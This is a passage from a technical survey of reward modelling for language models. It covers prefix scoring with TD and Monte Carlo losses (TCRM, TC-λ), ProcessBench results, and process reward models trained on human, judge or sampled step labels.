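Another option is to apply the Bradley-Terry loss directly to prefixes, as Rashid and colleagues do. For every $i$, they treat the first $i$ tokens of the preferred response as preferred to the first $i$ tokens of the rejected one. According to their lemma, with enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix leads to the preferred response.

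That can rank prefixes differently from the expected score. Suppose prefix A leads to a final score of 10 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7, while prefix B always leads to a score of 1. A has the higher expected score, 2.3, but under the Bradley-Terry model its response beats B's only 38% of the time. The lemma also can't hold exactly in every case. If a third prefix, C, always leads to a score of 0, then A beats C 49% of the time, but Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the A-B and B-C comparisons would predict 63%. Win probabilities averaged over continuations don't always follow the Bradley-Terry model, so no single score per prefix fits all three comparisons.

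*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses a more optimistic target, scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between the usual loss on whole responses and a second loss that matches a prefix's score to the highest score it can reach by adding one token. The maximum replaces the average in the Bellman equation, as it does in Q-learning. In the two-branch example, both the sound step and the flawed step would score 1, since a correct answer is possible after either. This target suits a system that can find the best completion, but it doesn't predict how well an ordinary continuation will do.

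### Two losses from reinforcement learning

TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the last tokens and adds two terms for each response. Write $r_k$ for the output at token $k$, $r_K$ for the output at the last token, and $\text{sg}$ for the stop-gradient operation:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

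The lookahead loss compares every earlier output with the final score. This is Monte Carlo learning, since the final score is the return from every prefix. The smoothness loss compares each output with the next one, as TD(0) does. For example, if the outputs along a response are 1, 3 and finally 2, the lookahead loss pulls the first two toward 2, while the smoothness loss pulls the first toward 3 and the second toward 2.

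The lookahead loss is the preference-score counterpart of training an outcome reward model by giving every token the right-or-wrong label of the whole response. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses right-or-wrong labels this way to train a small network that takes a language model's internal states as input. Because all prefixes of a response share one label, training can cover every position in parallel. The cross-entropy loss is lowest at the true values, provided the network can represent them.

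Nikulkov proves a lemma about each term. For the lookahead loss, fix a prefix and let $Z$ be the final score, which varies with how the response continues. Let $m$ be the average of $Z$ and $f$ the model's output at the prefix. Since $f$ can't depend on the continuation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-f)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z-m)^2\big] + (m-f)^2$$

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, $2(m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[Z-m]$, which is zero because the mean of $Z$ is $m$. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on $f$. The expected loss is therefore lowest when $f$ equals $m$, the expected final score. After the sound step in the two-branch example, the expected loss is $0.09 + (0.9-f)^2$. This is lowest at $f = 0.9$, even though every response scores 0 or 1.

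The proof of the lemma for the smoothness loss works backward from the end of the response. With the final score fixed, the best output one token earlier is the average final score given the text so far, by the argument just given. The best output one token before that is the average of those averages, weighted by how likely each next token is, which is again the average final score given the text so far. The same step applies at each earlier token back to the first, so the one-step targets give the same best outputs as the lookahead targets.

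The outputs then form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If an observer could predict that a score would rise over the next ten tokens, the current score would be too low. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome. In the two-branch example, the first step and the rest of the solution each contribute half of that variance.

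Accurate scores therefore have to change as a response gets longer, so "smoothness" is a slightly misleading name. A model that gave every prefix of every response the same score would be perfectly smooth but useless. The stop-gradient prevents the loss from rewarding smoothness for its own sake. Without it, training would adjust both outputs in each squared difference, and the best output at each point would lie halfway between the previous output and the expected next one. This is why full gradient descent gave the two branches values of 0.76 and 0.41.

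### What the training achieves

The lemmas assume that each prefix can have its own output and that averages are exact. Neither assumption holds in training, so the method has to be tested empirically. Nikulkov trained reward models from six sizes of Qwen3 and from Llama 3.1 8B, all open-weight language models. The dataset had 80,000 preference pairs, a tenth of them held out for testing. Training made one pass through the data, with a weight of 0.1 on the smoothness loss and 0.01 on the lookahead loss. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response had the higher score.

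| Starting model | Last token, standard | Last token, TCRM | Middle token, standard | Middle token, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

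The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "from 50% to 88.9%", which compares the best TCRM result with weaker baselines that perform at chance. Compared with its own baseline, the 32-billion-parameter model improves from 60.1% to 88.9%, which is still a large gain, with no loss of accuracy at the last token. The score for half of a response predicts the winner almost as well as the score for the whole response.

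A prefix can predict the outcome through style, for instance if one of the two writers is usually better and has a recognisable way of opening. Accurate middle-token scores therefore don't show that half the response contains most of what makes it good. Predictions based on style should be less accurate on other data, and the middle-token accuracy of a model trained on the main data set did fall, from 84.6% to 58.0%, on a different set of human preferences. But its last-token accuracy also fell, from 92.1% to 62.6%, so the prefix scores lost about as much accuracy as the scores for whole responses.

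In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the smoothness loss alone, at its usual weight, raised middle-token accuracy from 53% to 61%. The lookahead loss alone raised it to about 78%, and the two together raised it to 85%. The small gain from smoothness alone is consistent with one-step TD being slow. Increasing the smoothness weight to 30 times its usual value raised middle-token accuracy to 82%, but at 100 times, the accuracy of the final scores dropped to 87%.

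Results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests scores for finished responses in areas such as factuality, math and safety, are less uniform. TCRM beat the standard model in five of the six comparisons, for example by 74.4 to 73.4 with Qwen3 32B. With Qwen3 14B it lost, 71.1 to 72.2, mainly because of lower results in math and in the category for ties. This loss is an exception to Nikulkov's statement that TCRM consistently improves on the baselines at larger scales. Overall, the results suggest that training on prefixes leaves the final score about as good as before in the larger models. In PPO, the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, the same TCRM model can also serve as the value model.

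### Whether the scores are really expectations

A model can rank prefixes well even if its outputs are not expected scores. Nikulkov used three tests to check whether the outputs were expected scores, at 100 positions from the start of a response to its end, separately for preferred and rejected responses.

On average, early scores were lower than final scores for responses that people went on to prefer, and higher for those they rejected. This doesn't necessarily mean the model is flawed, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern. For example, on days when it rains, earlier forecasts of the chance of rain average below 100%.

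As expected, the squared error shrank as more of the response became visible. It didn't reach zero, because the score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token. Until then, the response could still add something right or wrong.

The outputs failed the remaining test. If a score is a true conditional expectation, nothing in the prefix, including the score itself, can predict how it will later change. But the scores were positively correlated with their later changes. High scores tended to rise further and low scores tended to fall further, which means the scores stay too close to the middle. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't use all the information in the prefix and that the conditional-expectation property holds only approximately.

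In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with 10 in place of 8. A standard reward model's outputs jump around throughout. TCRM's score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be correct. The recovery makes sense for a preference score, since one wrong number is better than several. It would not be justified if the final reward depended only on whether the whole list was right, because the error is permanent. When a different response continues to an eleventh number, TCRM's score falls there too.

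Another example is the response "It is Rome" to a question about the capital of Italy. The score falls during "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". The fall reflects a preference for direct answers, but the rise is harder to explain if the score is an expected score. Almost any competent writer would continue "It is" with "Rome", so an expected score should change little when the word appears. The model seems to raise the score when the answer appears rather than when it becomes likely, which would also make its earlier scores too low.

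### Finding the first wrong step

If the score drops where a response goes wrong, the drop might locate errors in mathematical reasoning without anyone having labeled the steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this. Each of its 3,400 cases has a math problem and a solution divided into steps, and the task is to identify the earliest step that contains an error or report that there is none. The benchmark ignores steps after the first error because people can reasonably disagree about whether they are correct, as when a solution wrongly finds $x = 2$ and then does flawless algebra with it.

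Twelve language models wrote the solutions, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked them. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if at least three out of five experts agreed on the location of the error, and they discarded about 30% in all. The problems come from four sources of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems).

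The score on each part, reported as F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. The harmonic mean prevents a model from scoring well by approving everything. A model that finds 30% of the errors and accepts 90% of the error-free solutions scores 45, while the ordinary average would be 60.

Turning a reward model's scores into a verdict requires a rule. Nikulkov tried several, such as calling a step wrong when the score falls by more than a threshold, and kept the rule and threshold that did best on the GSM8K part, so the results there are somewhat inflated. The model was a TCRM version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on mathematical solutions with labels only for the final answer. It scored 68.9 on GSM8K, 47.7 on MATH, 34.8 on OlympiadBench and 28.3 on Omni-MATH, an average of 44.9. A model trained on general preference data averaged 23.7.

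Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which was trained on step labels, averages 78.3. It is nine times as large as TCRM, but size explains little of the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter version reaches 73.5. The starting model may explain more, because the Qwen models specialise in mathematics. Among models built on Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM narrowly beats ImplicitPRM (43.2), which computes its scores from a language model's token probabilities. It also beats two process reward models (28.4 and 26.6) trained on cheaper step labels, which are based on whether sampled continuations reach the right answer.

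Even a perfect value function would not get full marks on this test, because its score falls when success becomes less likely, which doesn't always coincide with a mistake. In the two-branch example, a flawed step lowered the original model's chance of success to 0.2 but left the stronger model's at 0.7. Labels based on final answers also miss errors in solutions that still reach the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps were correct.

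TCRM had the best average among outcome-trained models in its own comparison in April 2026, but others soon scored higher. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports an average of 64.3 for a method that treats a solution as correct only if every prefix of it is correct, and learns which prefix is responsible when the answer is wrong. This assumption is false for solutions that recover from a mistake. With 20% label noise of this kind added, the average fell only to 62.0.

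Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery explicitly. For each step $t$, their model predicts the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the reasoning is valid after the step is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

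If the reasoning was valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new probability is 0.46. A label for the final answer applies only to the last $p_t$, but its gradient passes back through every earlier step, so no bootstrapping is needed. Each $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid at that step, whereas a value would also count the chance of a later repair.

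The experiments compare different kinds of labels using the same starting model, Qwen3 4B. The search column gives accuracy in beam search, in which a program repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

| Labels used in training | ProcessBench | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 69.5 |
| Steps only | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Both | 65.8 | 72.2 |

Training on outcome labels gives search scores about ten points higher than training on step labels, but slightly lower scores for finding errors. We would expect this if outcome labels teach the model to estimate something close to a value, because search depends on predicting which partial solutions will end well. The comparison isn't quite even, since final-answer labels are easier to obtain and the model saw three times as many solutions with them as with step labels. When Gan and colleagues trained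 on both but blocked the outcome gradient from reaching earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell to 61.8 and the search score to 65.5.

### TC-λ: the same idea for classifiers

Maystre and colleagues developed a similar method a year before TCRM, starting from the problem of classifying a sequence while it is still arriving. For example, a classifier might predict whether a film review is positive or whether a solution will reach the right answer. The class probabilities after $t$ tokens should equal the average of the class probabilities after $t+1$ tokens, taken over the possible next tokens. This is the Bellman equation for text with a single reward at the end.

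Take the case of two classes. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probability of a correct answer after $t$ tokens, and let $z$ be 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. The ordinary method, which the paper calls direct cross-entropy, uses $z$ as the target for every prefix. TC-λ, where TC stands for temporal consistency, computes a separate target for each prefix, working backward from the last token $T$:

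$$z_T = z, \qquad z_t = \lambda z_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{t+1}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between targets and predictions, averaged over the response:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The targets are those of TD(λ), again with a stop-gradient. Suppose the predictions after three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the answer turns out to be wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the three targets are all 0, as in the ordinary method. At $\lambda = 0$ they are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The final score of 0 has half the weight in the second target, which pulls the second prediction down, but the first target equals the current prediction, so it does not yet change that prediction. Computing the targets adds almost no compute to training.

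Maystre and colleagues adapt an example from Cheikhi and Russo to show why this could help. A sequence passes through several layers of $W$ states each, moving to a random state in the next layer at each step, and ends in one of two classes with equal probability. When the predictions are stored in a table and there are many sequences, the mean squared error for a state in the first layer is $W$ times smaller with temporal consistency than with the direct method. As in the web-page example, the gain comes from pooling sequences that started in different states.

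TC-λ also outperformed the direct method in experiments on four text-classification data sets, mostly on short prefixes. After four tokens, it identified the source of a newsgroup post 33.4% of the time, against 27.7% for the direct method. For the sentiment of film reviews, the figures were 64.7% and 63.5%. On whole texts, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other, with the direct method slightly ahead on newsgroup posts. On the data set of medical abstracts, the direct method needed a model about ten times larger to match TC-λ.

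The application closest to reward modeling is a verifier for GSM8K problems. Maystre and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B write 32 solutions to each of 7,473 problems. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem that had both, and trained a second copy of the model to tell them apart at every token. After eight tokens, the TC-λ verifier ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time, clearly more often than a verifier trained by the direct method.

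They then used the verifier to save computation. The usual best-of-N procedure writes $N$ complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score. Their version starts $2N$ solutions, pauses each after ten tokens, and finishes only the better-scoring half. At equal accuracy, it needed 23% to 33% fewer tokens. Because the baseline is ordinary best-of-N, this saving measures the effect of stopping early with a good verifier, and only part of it can be due to the temporal-consistency loss.

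The largest model in these experiments had 1.3 billion parameters. Nikulkov later tried TC-λ on larger reward models, combining it with the Bradley-Terry loss and replacing cross-entropy with squared error. With $\lambda = 0.95$, TC-λ had a middle-token accuracy of 62.0% for Qwen3 8B and 86.3% for Qwen3 14B, lower than TCRM's 74.3% and 88.7%. At 14B, however, TC-λ had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all the methods, 72.6.

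### Why bootstrapping should not help, and when it can

The result in the layered example depends on paths crossing, but prefixes form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Cheikhi and Russo's theorem therefore implies that TD has no advantage with a table of prefixes in the limit of large samples.

On a tree, the two methods in fact agree exactly for any data set, however small. Let $n_s$ be the number of recorded responses that begin with prefix $s$, and let $R_i$ be the final score of response $i$. For a finished response, both methods give the average recorded score. For any shorter prefix $s$, assume that they already agree on the prefixes $s'$ that are one token longer. Training TD on the same data until it settles then gives

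$$\hat V_{\text{TD}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \frac{n_{s'}}{n_s}\,\hat V_{\text{TD}}(s') = \sum_{s'} \frac{n_{s'}}{n_s}\cdot\frac{1}{n_{s'}}\sum_{i \text{ through } s'} R_i$$

$$= \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \text{ through } s} R_i = \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s)$$

The second line holds because every response that passes through $s'$ has also passed through $s$. Suppose six of ten recorded solutions start with the sound step and five of those six succeed, as does one of the other four. Monte Carlo learning gives the start a value of 6/10. TD computes $0.6 \times 5/6 + 0.4 \times 1/4$, which is also 0.6. In the layered chain, responses through $s'$ come from all $W$ states of the previous layer, so the counts no longer cancel.

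The table would be useless in any case, because beyond the first few tokens most prefixes occur in only one recorded response, and either method would give such a prefix that response's score. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises training every prefix on the single observed reward, because a value is an average over many continuations. The objection is sound for prefixes that occur only once, since a network that fits the one outcome exactly has memorised it. By the lookahead lemma, it does not hold when many responses share a prefix, because the best fit to many outcomes is their average. The paper instead fits the combined value of all the prefixes in a response to its reward, but this allows too high a value for one prefix to be offset by too low a value for another.

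Any real advantage of TD must therefore come from the network assigning similar values to similar prefixes, as if their paths had rejoined. But the network may also assign similar values to two prefixes when only one contains an arithmetic mistake. TD then passes the resulting error in the value estimate back to every earlier step, while Monte Carlo targets are correct on average.

Maystre and colleagues' comparison of TC-λ with direct training is the cleanest evidence that the benefit outweighs the harm, because only the loss and its tuning differ. On the medical abstracts, $\lambda = 1$ was not the best setting at any prefix length. For whole texts, the best settings across the four data sets were between 0.8 and 0.98, which correspond to looking about 5 to 50 tokens ahead. TCRM's higher accuracy with both losses than with the lookahead loss alone also supports this. However, some of that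 gain may come from heavier regularisation overall, since tripling the weight on the lookahead loss, without any smoothness loss, also improved middle-token accuracy by a few points.

The gains reported in *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) may come more from step labels than from bootstrapping. *TDRM* trains a process reward model with n-step TD and reports gains of up to 6.6% in best-of-N selection and up to 23.7% in tree search. The method gives each correct step a reward of at least 1 and then limits the target to the range from 0 to 1. By these formulas, the one-step target for a correct step before the end is always 1, whatever the model predicts for the next step. Longer targets do look ahead, but largely at the labels of the next few steps.

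Even in the cleaner comparison, the advantage on short prefixes might come from softer targets rather than shared representations. A target of 0.6 requires less extreme outputs than a target of 0 or 1, and softer targets can reduce overfitting by themselves. Maystre and colleagues noticed informally that their models overfitted less, which is consistent with both explanations. Training on equally soft targets that don't use the next prediction could separate the two. If the advantage disappeared, it would have come from carrying information backward between similar prefixes.

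## Scoring reasoning steps by sampling how they end

A training set usually contains only one ending for each prefix, which gives a noisy estimate of the prefix's value. When a program can check the final answer, a more direct method is to have a language model finish the prefix several times and count the successes. Since 2023, developers have used these counts instead of human judgements of each step to train process reward models. The success rate estimates how likely the response is to reach a correct answer from that step, whereas a human judge decides whether the step itself is correct.

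In the two-branch example, a checker should reject the flawed step whichever model continues from it, but the step's success rate is 0.7 with the stronger model because that model often repairs the mistake. On hard problems, a correct step can have a low value. If the model completes only 5% of proofs that open with a particular correct step, that step's value is 0.05.

A solution can also reach the right answer even though a mistake in it is never corrected. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The language model correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

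### Verifiers that score every token

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and the standard way of training a model to grade solutions to them. A language model, the generator, wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these marks.

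Cobbe and colleagues trained one version of the verifier to make a single prediction after the last token, and another to make a prediction after every token, which they call a "token-level value function". The continuation policy for these values is the generator, since it wrote all the endings. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first, because it had to predict outcomes from incomplete solutions, but it eventually became better at picking correct solutions. The single-prediction version soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting at every token makes the verifier judge the reasoning throughout, when it might otherwise just memorise the right answers.

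Uesato and colleagues tested whether a model trained on outcomes had learned to judge steps. They asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on whether the solver can still reach the correct solution from that step, so even these human labels mix a step's correctness with its prospects.

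The model trained on outcome labels agreed with those labels only 77% of the time, but with the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

An accurate value function would show a similar gap. Suppose we label a prefix "correct" whenever its value is above one half. With the original model of the two-branch example, this label always matches whether the first step is correct, but it matches the final outcome only 86% of the time, because correct first steps sometimes lead to wrong answers and flawed ones sometimes lead to right answers. With the stronger model, the label matches whether the step is correct only 60% of the time, because the flawed step's value is also above one half. Predicting value can't fully explain the finding, though, because Uesato and colleagues found similar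 results for the last step alone, where there is nothing left to predict. They also caution that the finding may be specific to math, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

The outcome-trained and step-trained models were about equally useful in practice. Uesato and colleagues measured how often a solution with the correct final answer contained a wrong step. The rate was 11.4% when they chose among 96 solutions by majority vote, 4.4% when the outcome-trained model helped to choose, and 3.5% when the step-trained model helped. The uncertainty ranges for the last two figures overlap almost completely, and the step-trained model had started from the outcome-trained model's weights.

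### Human labels for each step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on a much larger scale. Their data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. Besides positive and negative labels, it has neutral ones for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

The labels stop at the first incorrect step. For a correct solution, step labels and an outcome label therefore both indicate that every step is correct. If the solution is incorrect, both reveal that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. To get more out of each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

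The trained model outputs a probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions gave the correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the results for an outcome-trained model and for majority voting.

Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labelers to label both the individual steps and the whole solutions in a single set. Models trained on its step labels beat models trained on outcomes at every data size. Its labels for whole solutions were also better for training than a check of the final answer, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer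 through faulty reasoning.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Human step labels are expensive, especially for problems that only experts can check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they take from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to evaluate moves. The labeling works as follows:

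1. A language model writes a solution, with steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$, to a problem whose correct answer $a^*$ is known.
2. For each step $s_i$, another model, called the completer, receives the problem and the steps up to $s_i$ and writes $N$ separate continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. A program compares the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with $a^*$.
4. The step gets either a soft label, the share of answers that are correct, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
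5. A process reward model learns to predict the labels, with a cross-entropy loss at each step.

In symbols, the soft label is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prefix that ends with step $s_i$. The continuation policy is the completer, which need not be the model that wrote the solution.

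Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and $N = 8$ to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They found little difference between the two kinds of label, so they trained on the hard labels for convenience. The resulting reward model was better than an outcome-trained model at choosing among 256 solutions to a MATH problem. For example, when the solutions came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it chose a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the outcome-trained model.

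It also did better than a model trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions, which come from GPT-4 and differ from those of the open models in their tests.

### Sampling error and the hard label

A soft label is an average of $N$ results that are each 0 or 1. If the true success rate is $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

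With 8 continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error of a label is about 0.18. Almost three in ten such labels will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. The difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.25, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a step helped unless it changed the chance of success a great deal.

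Soft labels are correct on average, so a model that trains on many similar steps can still learn the true rates. Hard labels don't have this property. A step with success rate $p$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which gives the following figures:

| Step | Success rate | Labeled 1, $N=4$ | Labeled 1, $N=8$ | Labeled 1, $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed step, stronger model continues | 0.70 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
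| Flawed step, original model continues | 0.20 | 59% | 83% | 100% |
| Correct first step of a hard proof | 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 96% |

With 8 continuations, the flawed step usually passes and the correct step of the hard proof usually fails. Sampling more continuations makes the correct step more likely to pass, but also makes flawed steps more likely to pass.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had labeled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at $N = 4$ and less accurate with more continuations, which the team attributed to false positives. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as $N$ grew.

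Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With 8 continuations per step, a 16-step solution needs 128. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this for hard labels by using a binary search to find the first error. The search starts by sampling continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first error must be in the second half. Otherwise, it must be in the first half. The 16-step solution then needs about four rounds, or 32 continuations. The search relies on the assumption that if a prefix can't lead to the correct answer, neither can any extension of it.

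Another variant compares each step's success rate with that of the prefix before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applies this idea to writing software tests, and human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels. The first step has no earlier step to compare with, so it gets a positive label if at least half of its continuations succeed. If the success rates are accurate, this rule labels the flawed step in the two-branch example negative when the original model continues from it and positive when the stronger model does.

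### Sampled labels, a model's judgement and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter math model separately on labels from sampled continuations, from a language-model judge that checked each step, and from people. In the best-of-8 test, the trained model picks one of eight solutions to a problem, and the table gives the average accuracy over seven sets of problems. ProcessBench tests whether the model can find the first wrong step.

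| Source of labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

In the Qwen team's data, the judge's labels and the labels from sampled continuations cover the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. The human labels cover different solutions, which may explain part of their effect.

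The last three rows rank in the opposite order on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences are small, and every model did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2). On ProcessBench, the differences are large and depend on the difficulty of the problems. The model trained on the team's sampled labels beat the one trained on human labels 74.0 to 68.2 on grade-school problems, but lost 19.8 to 44.3 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH.

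On Omni-MATH, it also rejected 46% of the error-free solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels rejected 5%. A value model would make this kind of mistake because the chance of solving an olympiad problem is often still low after a correct step.

Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their view, a process reward model should definitively evaluate the current step, while a value model predicts what will happen later. They argue that training a process reward model on sampled labels mixes this prediction into its evaluation. Some of their other results support this reading.

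Some ProcessBench solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels. High scores for these solutions are justified as predictions of success, since the final answers are right.

The step scores also have to be combined into a score for the whole solution. Using the last step's score worked better than multiplying the scores or taking the lowest for the model trained on sampled labels, but worse for models trained on human or judge labels. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but if each is the probability of eventual success, the last score already accounts for the earlier steps. When the stronger model repairs the flawed step and gets the right answer, the values after the two steps are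 0.7 and 1. Their product, 0.7, penalises the solution for a mistake it has repaired. The best-of-8 results in the table use the product, so they probably understate how well the sampled labels work for choosing solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many successful continuations a step needed to be labeled positive. Requiring more than one made the results worse on both tests. Requiring only one is the weakest criterion, and it comes closest to testing whether the problem can still be solved after that step.

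To fix this, they combined sampling with the judge, keeping a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A model trained on this smaller set matched the judge-trained model on ProcessBench. After filtering, hard labels clearly outperformed soft ones. This is expected when the aim is to check steps, because a soft label gives a correct step a lower score if the problem is hard to finish. The filter also produced the training labels for the Qwen models that scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

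Zhang and colleagues call the sampled labels noisy, but a label of 0.7 for the flawed step is exactly right as the step's value and is an error only if it is meant to judge whether the step is correct. Experiments by Gan and colleagues fit this view, since outcome labels gave better search results and step labels were slightly better for finding errors.

Whether a step is correct depends on a convention about what counts as an error, though not on which model continues the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that is not justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A model trained on the Lean labels should therefore flag errors too early by ProcessBench's standard, and the number of early flags rose from 158 to 379 over three successive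 checkpoints. Translation into Lean also introduces errors. In one case, a mathematically sound step got a negative label because its Lean version named a library theorem in a form that the checker did not accept.

### Process rewards defined as values

Other researchers want a process reward to be a value. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) uses the same kind of label, computed from 8 continuations, and calls it a state value. The fullest argument for this definition comes from work on agents, which are language models that act over many turns in an environment such as a shopping website.

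In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent's actions are often neither correct nor incorrect. An agent that clicks the wrong button can go back to the previous page and lose one turn. They therefore score an action by its promise (its action value $Q$) and its progress (its advantage). As in text generation, the advantage is the difference between two successive action values if the environment is deterministic and the only reward comes at the end.

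Let $q_t$ be the model's score for the agent's $t$-th action and $\hat Q_t$ the label for that action. The loss has one term for promise and one for progress:

$$L = \tfrac12\big(q_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\,\big[(q_t - q_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

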